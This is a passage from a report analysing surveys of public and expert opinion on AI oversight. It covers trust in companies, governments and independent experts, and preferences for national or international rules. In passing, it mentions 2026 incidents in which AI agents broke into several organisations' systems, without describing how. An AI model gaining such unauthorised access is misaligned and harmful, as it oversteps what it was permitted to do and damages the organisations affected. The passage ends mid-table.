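Politicians can more easily ignore a majority when the issue is a low priority for the public, particularly if a smaller group cares a great deal and can pay for lobbyists. But they sometimes act anyway. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Eichen and colleagues note that many state officials of both parties had opposed the moratorium, and that the vote matched what most Americans wanted. Creating an agency is far harder than removing a clause from a bill, however, because it requires money, staff and the president's signature.

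### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed opinion

Concern about AI was growing before the summer's incidents. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In June, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year earlier, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

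| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| There should be more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |
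| AI is one of the top five issues (Navigator Research) | 7% (December 2025) | 21% (October 2026) |

Quinnipiac's figure hardly changed between March and September, even though most of the incidents became public during that time. The 3-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is small enough to be due to chance. Navigator's 6-point rise in support for regulation is more likely to be real, but the earlier poll was from December 2025, so part of the rise may have come before the incidents.

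Annenberg is the only one of these pollsters to have questioned largely the same people twice about regulation. Between its spring survey and a second one that ended on 19 July, the share who said the government had done too little rose from 65% to 68%. The true change is likely to be between a fall of 2 points and a rise of 7, so opinion may not have changed. Most of the incidents became public only after the second survey, so it is a useful measure of opinion just before them. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose much more over the same months, from 49% to 61%. People seem to change their minds faster in response to a nearby building, with its noise and demand for electricity, than in response to a debate about regulation.

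People did pay more attention to AI after the incidents. Ten of the 14 points that AI gained in Navigator's list of priorities came between August and October. An effect is easier to see in this measure because few people had made AI a priority before, whereas a large majority already wanted more regulation.

The polls cannot separate the effect of the break-ins from the effect of hearing the people who build AI say that it is moving too fast. AI executives called for a slowdown in September, and 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news about companies calling for one. In the same months, a researcher left Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, and data centres became an issue in many local races during the midterm campaign.

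## Whom people would trust to run it

Surveys about who should oversee AI get different results, in large part because their questions and answer options differ. When the research organisation RAND asked Americans in spring 2025 whom they would trust most with advanced AI, the largest group chose "none of the above", and partnerships were the most popular of the named options. In October 2026 Navigator Research asked whom people trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts came first by a wide margin, and only 21% picked an international organisation.

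### RAND's two questions

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) describes the RAND survey of 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. Respondents rated, on a scale up to 10, how important it was to monitor the most capable AI systems for safety and have a "responsible entity" oversee them. 78% chose 6 or more, and 48% chose 10. The question was easy to agree with because it mentioned no costs and described the overseer as responsible.

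Respondents could pick only one answer to the question "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" The options, listed in random order, were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above".

"None of the above" was the most popular answer. Among people who chose something else, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government had moderate support. These results put a lower limit on the share who chose "none". Call that share *x*. Each partnership won less than *x*, so together they won less than 2*x*. But they also won more than half of the remaining answers, so

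2*x* > (1 − *x*) / 2

which means that *x* is more than one fifth. The partnerships' lead is therefore a lead among people who named somebody, and a sizeable group did not.

Sargent and colleagues interpret choosing "none of the above" as having no opinion, since the list had no "don't know" option. Another of their results supports this. People who attached more importance to American leadership in AI were more likely to choose any of the other answers, including a foreign government, over "none". Caring about American leadership is unlikely to make someone want a foreign government in charge. A simpler explanation is that people with little interest in AI rated American leadership as less important and then chose "none".

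But some respondents probably meant the answer literally. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of another 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, one in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The share was 26% among people who scored best on a test of what AI can already do, so ignorance about AI does not fully explain the distrust.

### Operating AI and overseeing it

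RAND's wording is also a problem, because managing and operating an AI system is different from overseeing it. The operator runs the computers, decides who can use the model and fixes it when it fails, while an overseer checks the operator's work. The FDA approves drugs, but few people would want it to manufacture them.

Someone who wanted Google to run its own models under strict federal inspection would have had to answer "private firms", which looks like support for self-regulation. Someone who wanted a purely public regulator might still have picked a public-private partnership, because running AI takes engineers as well as officials.

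Sargent and colleagues deliberately asked who should run advanced AI because they thought people would find this easier to answer than a question about a "governance architecture". Some proposals would also limit who may operate the most capable models. Because the question was about running AI, the answers are better evidence about a joint laboratory modelled on CERN than about an inspectorate. However, some respondents may have taken it as a question about oversight, since the answer "no oversight necessary" makes sense only if it is read that way.

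### What people who care about monitoring choose

The survey is more informative about which people chose which answer. Sargent and colleagues used a multinomial logit regression, a method that estimates how each characteristic of a respondent relates to a choice among several options when the other characteristics stay the same. It compares every option with "none of the above". The odds of an option are the number of people who choose it divided by the number who choose "none". If somebody's rating of the importance of monitoring rises by *d* points, the odds change by a factor of

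e^(*b* × *d*)

where *b* is the coefficient that the regression estimates for that option. For a multinational partnership *b* is 0.208, so five more points multiply the odds by e^(0.208 × 5), or about 2.8. For private firms *b* is −0.097, and the same five points multiply the odds by about 0.6.

In an example with invented starting numbers, among people who rate monitoring at 5, 50 choose a multinational partnership and 50 choose private firms for every 100 who choose "none". Among otherwise similar people who rate it at 10, about 141 would choose the partnership and 31 would choose private firms for every 100 who choose "none". The odds of choosing the US government also rise, by a factor of about 1.7, while the odds of choosing a public-private partnership hardly change.

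The people who most want monitoring are less willing than others to leave AI to companies. They are also the most likely to follow a debate about a new oversight body, so their preferences deserve more attention than the overall ranking. The regression does not show that wanting monitoring causes this reluctance, since a general distrust of business could produce both.

A five-point increase in concern about Chinese leadership in AI roughly doubles the odds of choosing the US government and multiplies the odds of choosing private firms by 1.7, but has no clear effect on the odds of choosing a multinational partnership. According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of the same respondents rated their concern about China at 6 or more.

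Choices also varied by income and sex. The odds of choosing a public-private partnership were two and a half to three times as high for people in households earning at least $50,000 a year as for people in households earning under $25,000. The odds of choosing private firms were about 2.6 times as high for men as for women. These odds are all relative to choosing "none of the above", so poorer people and women may have distrusted these institutions more, or may have been less willing to pick one.

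### How the list of options changes the winner

Navigator Research asked people to choose up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside the government and the AI industry were the choice of 48%, and 33% chose a new federal agency similar to the FDA. AI companies were chosen by 21%, as was an international organisation, such as one run by the UN. Another 17% trusted nobody on the list.

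A third survey helps separate the effect of the list from that of allowing several choices. In August 2026 Just Capital, which studies how large companies can earn public trust, asked 1,000 US adults to choose who should monitor AI safety. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports no consensus.

| | Sargent and colleagues | Navigator Research | Just Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
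| Task | Manage and operate AI | Regulate AI | Monitor AI safety |
| Choices allowed | One | Up to three | One |
| Government option | The US government | A new federal agency similar to the FDA | A federal agency similar to the FDA |
| Expert option | None | Independent experts outside government and industry | An international board of industry experts |
| International option | A multinational partnership, or a foreign government | An international organisation, such as one run by the UN | The same board of industry experts |
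| Most popular answer | None of the above | Independent experts (48%) | The federal agency (23%) |

The same opinion can produce different results in different polls, depending on the options offered. Suppose a voter wants independent scientists to check AI models, would accept a new regulator as second best, and distrusts AI companies, the UN and the current administration. In Navigator's poll, she picks both the experts and the new agency. RAND's list includes neither, so she answers "none of the above" or settles for a partnership. Just Capital counts her as a supporter of the federal agency.

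Allowing three choices also raises the figure for every option. Navigator's 48% includes people who would put experts second or third. With only one choice allowed, no option in Just Capital's survey won even a quarter of respondents. An industry coalition of AI leaders came second with 18%, the international board got 13%, and 20% were not sure. (The published summary attributes the agency's 23% to daily AI users, but 29% of daily users chose the industry coalition, so the 23% appears to describe all adults.)

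The names given to these bodies also affect how people answer. "The US government" makes people think of the administration in office, whereas a new agency has no record to dislike and benefits from some of the FDA's reputation. People might take a "multinational partnership" to mean a few close allies, or even a group of companies. Navigator's example of an international organisation prompts people to answer based on their opinion of the UN.

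People may trust an international body more if it is described as "scientific". When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first. National regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations followed, with technology companies fourth. Respondents who knew least about AI's present abilities put technology companies first.

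Public opinion changed too little between the RAND and Navigator surveys to explain such different rankings. Some people may have changed their minds in the eighteen months between the surveys, when AI agents broke into several organisations' systems, but overall support for regulation moved by only a few points.

### Companies against government

Polls that name both companies and government disagree about which of them people trust more.

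| Question | Companies | Government | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom do you trust to govern AI? (Fathom, spring 2026) | 61% | 51% for federal agencies, 37% for elected officials | 71% |
| Whom do you most trust to regulate AI? Up to three choices (Navigator Research, October 2026) | 21% | 33% for a new federal agency | 48% |
| Who should have the final say in a safety dispute? (Verasight, June 2026) | 16% | 49% | Not offered |
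| Who is better trusted to judge whether a particular model is safe? (Verasight, June 2026) | 14% for Anthropic | 30% | Not offered |

Fathom's *AI Governance* stands out because it found trust in companies to be 10 points higher than trust in federal agencies. Respondents could express trust in several groups, so they did not have to choose between a company and an agency. In Verasight's questions, companies and the government were in conflict, and people sided with the government by two or three to one.

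The results are consistent if people trust companies' knowledge more than their motives. An engineer who built a model probably understands it better than an official does, which is a reason to trust companies with part of the job. But a company that disagrees with a safety regulator usually has money at stake. When Verasight asked about the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43% of respondents thought the rules were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

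People trust the leaders of AI companies even less. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 74% had little or no trust in them, El Balad reported. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an October survey of 2,980 Americans by the University of Southern California, in which 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society in developing data centres. Some of that distrust may come from anger over electricity bills and noise, so the figure could be lower for AI safety.

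Just after the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Verasight asked people whom they trusted more, the government or Anthropic, to determine whether a particular model was safe. 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%. Democrats also trusted the government more, even though a Republican administration was making the decision.

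People in other countries also tend to prefer public governance to private self-regulation, according to a seven-country experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026).

### Wanting regulation from a government one distrusts

Preferring the government to companies is a low bar. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 44% of Americans trusted the United States a lot or some to regulate AI effectively, and 47% had little or no trust in it to do so. In the University of Southern California survey, 59% did not trust the national government at all to act in society's interest on data centres. Yet 76% of the same respondents said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The smallest possible overlap is

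76% + 59% − 100% = 35%

So at least a third of Americans want more AI regulation from a government they do not trust at all on a closely related subject. The older surveys that Dreksler and colleagues reviewed also show distrust of both companies and governments.

One way to satisfy these people is to divide the work. In a 2025 Gallup survey, reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests. 54% wanted the government to be responsible for writing the rules and 53% wanted companies to write them jointly, while only 16% wanted each company to write its own. Respondents could evidently support more than one arrangement. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this division, since private assessors would examine the largest developers and the commerce secretary would have the power to stop them.

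In the Fox News poll from May 2026, 54% of voters gave the technology industry a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, and 39% gave state governments the same. People can hold someone responsible because they distrust them, so the 54% is weak evidence of support for self-regulation. Most people would say that a factory is responsible for cleaning up a river it has polluted, and they would still want somebody else to test the water.

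In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 52% wanted the US federal government rather than the states to take the lead, though a third were unsure.

### How far trust in independent experts would go

Independent experts come first in the polls by Fathom and Navigator, and Fathom found the same order in all three of its surveys. Fathom has an interest in this result because it has promoted California's SB 813, the bill to let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, and public preference for outside experts helps its case. But Fathom does not accept donations from corporations, including AI developers, and Navigator's similar ranking makes it unlikely that the lead is just a product of Fathom's questions.

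A more serious doubt is that nobody has told respondents who the experts are. The word "independent" makes the experts sound trustworthy, and respondents can't hold past mistakes against an unnamed group. A real body would need members, money and legal powers. If the president appointed the members, half the country might think them partisan, and if AI companies paid them, few people would still call them independent.

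Americans' confidence in scientists fell after experts' advice began to affect daily life in the pandemic. According to Pew Research Center, the share with at least a fair amount of confidence dropped from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023. Confidence had been similar in both parties, but it fell much further among Republicans than among Democrats. Experts who delayed a popular AI product, or approved one that later caused harm, could face the same kind of scrutiny.

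A conjoint experiment could test how much the appeal of "independent experts" depends on who appoints them, who pays them and whether they have worked for an AI company. Researchers could vary these details while keeping the body's powers the same. This could be a better test than another survey with a list of institutions.

### Trust before the incidents

In June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, Americans already had only low to moderate trust in any kind of organisation to develop and manage AI in the public interest. This finding comes from a survey of 2,000 Americans reported in Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

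Zhang and Dafoe asked separately about building AI and managing it, and the answers differed. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reported that people most trusted university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%) to build it. The Center for the Governance of AI (2019) reported that people trusted technology companies and non-governmental organisations more than the government to manage it. The military is part of the government, so people's trust in an institution depended on the job. This is another reason to be careful with RAND's question, which combined operating AI with managing it.

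Companies' advantage over the government has since become much less certain. They still lead in Fathom's survey but trail the government by a wide margin in Verasight's. Because the questions differ, the surveys cannot show whether trust in companies has fallen since 2018, or by how much.

Zhang and Dafoe also found that people who trusted these institutions more were no more likely to support developing AI. Research on other new technologies had led them to expect a link. In 2018 AI may have been too unfamiliar for people to connect the technology with the organisations behind it.

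By 2023, trust in AI's developers was associated with opinions about AI policy. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 1,099 US adults to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which ran from May to July 2023. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 3.1 for governments and 3.4 for companies, both below the midpoint of 4. But respondents tended to agree that governments have the power to enforce AI regulation effectively, with an average of 4.8.

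Bullock and colleagues then estimated what predicted support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced AI, such as systems smarter than humans. They measured effects in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers vary around the average. Perceived risk had the largest effect. Among people with the same levels of trust and similar backgrounds, one standard deviation more perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.59 more for bans. The figures for trust in government were only 0.16 and 0.12.

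Bullock and colleagues conclude that people with more trust in government favour regulation, but this holds only after controlling for trust in companies and in AI. Without this adjustment, trust in government is almost uncorrelated with support for slowing AI (−0.05).

The reason is that trust tends to come as a package. Before the researchers took perceived risk into account, they estimated effects on support for slowing AI of +0.23 for trust in government, −0.27 for trust in companies and −0.37 for trust in AI. A person one standard deviation above average in trust in government is typically also 0.50 above average in trust in companies and 0.39 in trust in AI. The combined effect is

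0.23 − (0.27 × 0.50) − (0.37 × 0.39) ≈ −0.05

so the trust in companies and AI that usually accompanies trust in government cancels out its effect. The survey asked about slowdowns and bans, and its results might not hold for a licensing agency, which people could support without wanting AI to slow down. But if they do hold, the strongest supporters of a new regulator would be people who fear AI, many of whom have little faith in the government that would run it.

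## Whether people prefer national or international oversight

Most people surveyed would accept either national or international rules for AI. When they have to choose, they usually prefer international rules by a small margin. The main exceptions are the United States and China, whose companies build the most advanced models. Surveys give only limited support to the idea that an international body might appeal to people who want AI regulated but do not trust their own government to do it.

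### The seven-country experiment

The most thorough study of the question is the one that Lundgren and Tallberg, political scientists at two Swedish universities, published in July 2026. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. They used a conjoint experiment in which proposals for regulating AI varied in three features:

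- its purpose, which was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation
- who would develop the rules, either government authorities or technology firms
- the level at which the rules would apply, either national or international

Respondents compared nine pairs of plans for AI rules, picking one plan from each pair and then rating both from 1 to 7. For example, one plan might have governments make national rules that strengthen safety, while the other has technology firms make international rules that strengthen innovation. Three pairs were about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Before comparing plans for each area, respondents read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that area.

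People chose proposals for international rules 2.9 percentage points more often than proposals for national rules. They preferred government rules to company rules by the same margin. Their preference for safety proposals over innovation proposals was much larger, at 12.5 points.

### What 12 points means

The 12.5-point gap understates how often people put safety first, because it includes pairs of proposals with the same purpose, which pull the average towards an even split. If both aimed at safety, for example, one won and the other lost whatever the respondent thought about safety.

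Three features with two versions each make eight possible proposals. The survey never paired a proposal with an identical one, so each faced one of the seven others, and three of those seven shared its purpose. The purpose was therefore the same in 3/7 of pairs, or 43%, and different in 4/7. Only the pairs that differed contribute to the gap. If *s* is the share of choices that went to safety in those pairs, then

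4/7 × (*s* − (1 − *s*)) = 0.125

which gives *s* ≈ 0.61. When one proposal offered safety and the other innovation, people chose safety about 61% of the time. The same calculation for the 2.9-point gap gives 52.6% for international rules and 47.4% for national ones.

These figures are shares of choices, not of people, so somebody who would like international rules might still pick a national proposal because it was the one that aimed at safety. The experiment measures how much each feature matters when people have to weigh it against the others, and whether regulation is national or international matters much less than its purpose.

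Making a proposal international instead of national raised its average rating by only 0.06 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.22 for aiming it at safety. Even the less popular versions of each feature had average ratings above the midpoint, so people who preferred one level of oversight were generally willing to accept the other.

The preference for international rules also seems less settled than the preference for safety. It was about 3 points stronger in the last subject a respondent saw than in the first, whereas the preference for safety did not clearly change. Some people may have formed a view on the level of regulation only during the survey. Inattention could also have made both preferences look weaker than they were, since about 39% of respondents failed a demanding test of whether they read the questions to the end, and the preferences were slightly stronger among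 those who passed.

The proposals did not name any actual body. The introduction described national rules as "set nationally by each country" and international ones as "agreed internationally by many countries". The international description would fit a treaty that every government enforced on its own companies, or a standard that technology firms agreed among themselves. Respondents did not hear about inspectors, the UN or the possibility that other countries might outvote their own. The results therefore show attitudes to shared rules, and are only indirect evidence of support for an inspectorate.

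### Which countries lean which way

The table converts each country's results into the share of choices that went to safety, government or international rules when the two proposals differed on that feature.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 58% | 48% | 54% |
| China | 51% | 59% | 46% |
| Germany | 68% | 55% | 54% |
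| India | 53% | 51% | 55% |
| South Africa | 62% | 47% | 56% |
| United Kingdom | 69% | 55% | 53% |
| United States | 65% | 52% | 50% |
| All seven | 61% | 53% | 53% |

Five countries lean towards international rules, and China leans towards national ones. The American result is 50.3%, with a margin of error of about 1 point, so the sample was large enough to show that Americans are close to evenly divided. (The Chinese and Indian results on safety, and the Indian and South African results on government, are too near 50% to show a clear preference.)

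Lundgren and Tallberg compare this pattern to opinion on trade and the environment, which also tends to follow a country's competitive position. The explanation is plausible, because South Africa's government has little authority over companies in California or Hangzhou, and shared rules would give it some influence. The American and Chinese governments already have authority over their own companies and would have to share it. But seven countries are too few to test this properly, and people in China may answer cautiously when surveyed about their government's role.

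Distrust of one's own government does not explain the pattern well. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, found that a median of 55% of adults across 25 countries trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Trust was highest in India, yet Indian participants in the experiment leaned towards international rules more than those from any other country except South Africa.

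People's general views on international cooperation predict their preference better. Before the experiment, respondents said whether their country should work with others on global problems even at some cost to its sovereignty. Those who agreed clearly preferred international rules for AI, while those who disagreed had almost no preference between national and international rules.

Governments do not closely follow these public preferences. Of the five countries that lean international, only Germany and South Africa were among the original signatories of the September 2026 statement calling for an international institution. China's government supports a larger UN role, although its public was the only one to lean national. A preference as weak as 53% to 47% probably puts little pressure on any government.

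Lundgren and Tallberg argue that American policy, which emphasizes innovation, market-led governance and national flexibility, is the approach furthest from what citizens, including Americans, want. Their American results support this on safety and, less strongly, on government control, but not on whether rules should be national or international, since Americans were indifferent between the two.

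Support for international rules also varied slightly by subject. People chose them in about 54% of the relevant choices on warfare, compared with 52% on the workplace and 51% on policing. A weapon that one country builds is an obvious danger to others, whereas people may see software that screens job applicants as a domestic matter. However, the UN's new scientific panel on AI covers only non-military uses, so it excludes warfare, where support for international rules was highest.

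### Elite and non-elite respondents

President Trump's phrase "globalist scheme" suggests that a small elite favours international control of AI and ordinary people do not. A rough check is possible with data from Lundgren and Tallberg, who compared 1,632 respondents who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs with 6,446 who had none of these.

The two groups did not clearly differ on whether rules should be national or international. The elite respondents' lean towards international rules was 1.5 points larger than the other group's, which could easily be chance. But their preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points smaller, and their preference for government over company rules was 8.6 points larger.

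This comparison was not planned in advance, and part of the difference may come from nationality. About 48% of Indian respondents and 35% of Chinese respondents met the survey's definition of high income, compared with about 13% in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The elite group may therefore overrepresent China and India, where the preference for safety was weakest. Its members were also well-paid professionals in general, so their answers are weak evidence of what AI researchers or politicians think.

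### Support when people do not have to choose

People express much more support for international regulation when they can also support other kinds. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) asked people in 47 countries whether they agreed that each of five kinds of regulator should regulate AI. More than 48,000 people took part, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), and the survey began in November 2024.

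| AI should be regulated by | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| International laws and regulation | 76% | 15% | 9% |
| Industry, government and existing regulators together | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| The government or existing regulators | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| The industry that uses or develops AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64% | 21% | 15% |

International law came first in most countries, and support for it ranged from 60% to 86%. If 76% of people agreed with international law and 69% agreed with regulation by their government, at least 45% agreed with both, so the 76% is not the share who want international regulation instead of national regulation.

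All five statements were worded in the same direction, so acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, would have raised every figure. The differences between the rows are more reliable than the percentages, because raising two figures equally doesn't change the gap between them. International law's 7-point lead over national government is consistent with the small lead that Lundgren and Tallberg found.

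A dedicated AI regulator had the least support of the five, although 64% still favoured one. Many people may think that existing regulators can do the job, or may not want to pay for another one. Most respondents (83%) were unaware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. The University of Melbourne and KPMG asked about AI systems in general or about particular applications, so the results do not show what people would want for the most advanced models.

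### Why American polls disagree

American support for international oversight has ranged from 34% to 77%, depending on the question.

| Pollster and date | Question | For international oversight | For acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation, February 2024 | Create an international agency to set standards for large-scale AI, monitor compliance and inspect | 77% | Not offered |
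| Fathom, January–February 2026 | International cooperation on AI | 47% | Not offered |
| Fathom, January–February 2026 | International cooperation if the United States has to cede control | 34% | Not offered |
| Fathom, January–February 2026 | International coordination on AGI, or full US control of its own path | 49% | 41% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Coordinate with other countries, or act independently | 51% | 49% |

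The highest figure comes from the 2024 survey by Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which asked about an agency modelled on the IAEA. Support was 71% among Republicans and 84% among Democrats. Voters first read arguments on both sides, including the warning that international agencies may abuse their power. They did not have to choose between the agency and American independence, so voters who wanted both could support the agency.

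Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file, to choose whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. Coordination led by 2 points, well within the margin of error. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone, and independents were evenly divided. Age made less difference, with voters over 65 favouring coordination by 54% to 45% and voters under 30 divided.

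In the same poll, 80% gave priority to protecting the public interest and 19% to promoting innovation, while respondents split 51–49 on coordination. The American results in the seven-country experiment were similar, with a strong preference for safety but none between national and international regulation. The two studies used quite different methods, and both indicate that Americans care much more about the purpose of the rules than about whether other countries help to write them.

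Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reported that, in Fathom's survey of 2,036 people, support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to cede control. But when Fathom offered a direct choice, 49% preferred international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, and 41% preferred full American control. Both questions involve giving up some control, but people seem to resist this more when it is presented as a loss than when they are asked to choose between cooperating and going it alone.

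Fathom also found that 83% would slow the development of AGI until people understand the risks better, though many of them evidently don't want other countries to have a say in a slowdown.

Political change between 2024 and 2026 could explain part of the gap between the Maryland and Fox results. In early 2024 the United States was leading a UN resolution on AI, and by 2026 its president opposed global governance. The Maryland researchers did not report a new figure for the AI agency, but they repeated a related question. In 2024, 81% wanted a treaty against autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire without human control, enforced by an international agency. By summer 2025 support had fallen to 74%, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats, according to the Program for Public Consultation.

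The fall of 7 points in a year and a half is far smaller than the 26-point gap between the Maryland and Fox results, and it happened while the American government opposed such a treaty. The question format therefore probably explains more of the gap than the passage of time does, although weapons may be a special case.

The weapons question also suggests that Americans can accept a serious limit on sovereignty. The proposal in the Maryland researchers' 2024 survey text would require member countries to let a UN agency inspect their weapons systems. Four in five voters accepted this, although it is a larger concession than most AI proposals require. They had read that other members would accept the same inspections, whereas the phrase "ceding control" draws attention only to what the United States would give up. A poll could measure how much this difference in wording matters by giving each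 description of an AI inspectorate to a random half of its sample.

Concern about China does not necessarily make people oppose cooperation either, as Sargent and colleagues found.

Party differences matter more in practice than the national average because a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, so supporters would have to win over many Republicans. Republican voters backed the agency in the Maryland survey but preferred independence in the Fox poll, and Fathom found that Republicans were the only group to favour national control over coordination on AGI. Opponents of a treaty would try to make the debate about American independence, as Trump has already done.

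Lundgren and Tallberg found no such divide between left and right, but they measured ideology by views on income equality, private ownership and the welfare state. An American can be conservative on those issues without sharing the Republican Party's current view of international organisations, so their measure may miss the division that matters most in the Senate.

### Trust in the EU, the United States and China

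If countries do not create a new body, an existing power might set the rules that others follow. Among the European Union, the United States and China, people trust the EU most to regulate the use of AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025). The surveys took place in 25 countries between January and June 2025, IT-Online reported.

| Regulator | Median trust across 25 countries | Median distrust | Trust among Americans |
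|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 43% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 44% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% |

The median share of people who trusted their own country to regulate AI was 55%, and trust in the EU was almost as high, at 53%. The median is the middle result when countries are ranked in order, so a large country like India counts no more than a small one like Greece. Americans trusted the EU to regulate AI about as much as they trusted their own country.

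Trust in the EU on AI varies widely, even among its members. About seven in ten adults in Germany and the Netherlands trusted it, but only about four in ten did in Greece and Italy. Outside the EU, a majority trusted it in Nigeria, Australia, Indonesia, Kenya and Canada, while a third or fewer did in Mexico, Argentina and Brazil.

Trust in the United States was highest in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya, where at least six in ten people trusted it, and low in most of Europe. Trust in China was highest in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, where more people trusted it than distrusted it. Only 7% of people in Japan trusted China. Younger adults trusted China more than older adults did in 19 of the countries. The gap was especially large in Spain, where 54% of adults under 35 trusted China, compared with 21% of those aged 50 or over.

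These answers partly reflect what people think of each power in general. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In Turkey, the equivalent figures for the United States were 57% and 12%. Trust also varied with political views. In Germany, 43% of supporters of the right-wing populist AfD trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78% of other Germans. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States, compared with 15% of those on the left.

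Trust of this kind could change with an election or a trade dispute, even if AI policy stayed the same. Pew Research Center asked about regulating AI effectively, which is different from having authority over other countries. A Kenyan may think the EU regulates AI well in Europe without wanting it to make rules for Kenya.

The lack of trust between the two leading AI powers is a particular problem for a treaty. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China, which was not among Pew's 25 countries. People in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival government least. An agreement that relied on each side's word would therefore be hard to defend to either public. Inspection could help, but many people might object to inspectors from the rival country. The IAEA has handled a similar problem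 by letting states reject individual inspectors.

### What kind of international agreement

Distrust of the major powers may explain why people prefer the UN to any of them as the leader of an international agreement. *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports preliminary results from a conjoint experiment conducted between June and August 2024 with 45,135 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China. The proposals varied in how many countries would take part, who would write the rules, how strongly they would be enforced and which dangers they would cover.

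Respondents preferred agreements with more member countries, in proposals that ranged from 40 to 160 of the world's 195 countries. Across the six countries, they preferred proposals led by the UN to those led by the United States, China, the EU, or India and Brazil together. They also wanted some way of enforcing the rules. Every proposal was international, so the experiment cannot show how many people would prefer national rules.

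The UN's lead and the Navigator Research poll, in which only 21% of Americans picked an international organisation, such as one run by the UN, can both hold because respondents were offered different alternatives. The poll's alternatives were independent experts and a new American agency, while Gallego and colleagues compared the UN mainly with governments that have interests of their own. People can prefer the UN to the US or Chinese government as the author of a global agreement and still prefer independent experts to all three.

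The preference for wide membership is awkward for plans like Robert Trager's, which would start with a small group of willing countries. A small group can agree sooner and set stricter standards, but people may see its rules as imposed by a few governments on the rest. The Financial Action Task Force, on which Trager models his plan, also began small and gained wider acceptance later. Governments that copied it could publish the terms for joining at the start, so that other countries would know how to get a vote on the rules.

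## What AI experts want, and where they differ from the public

People use the term "AI experts" for three groups with different knowledge and interests. Technical researchers develop AI methods or study how models behave. Governance specialists study laws, standards and companies' safety practices. Company leaders decide what to build, and regulation affects their profits. Large surveys cover mainly technical researchers. Surveys of governance specialists are small, and company leaders express their views mostly in interviews, essays and open letters.

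### Experts and the American public in 2024

The best comparison of experts and the public comes from two Pew Research Center surveys, reported in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults from 12 to 18 August 2024, using a panel recruited from randomly selected home addresses. It surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States from 14 August to 31 October 2024.

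Pew drew its experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024. Some conferences covered business, policy or ethics, so the sample includes other specialists as well as technical researchers. Nobody knows the exact make-up of the profession, so Pew could not weight the answers to match it.

| View | AI experts | US adults |
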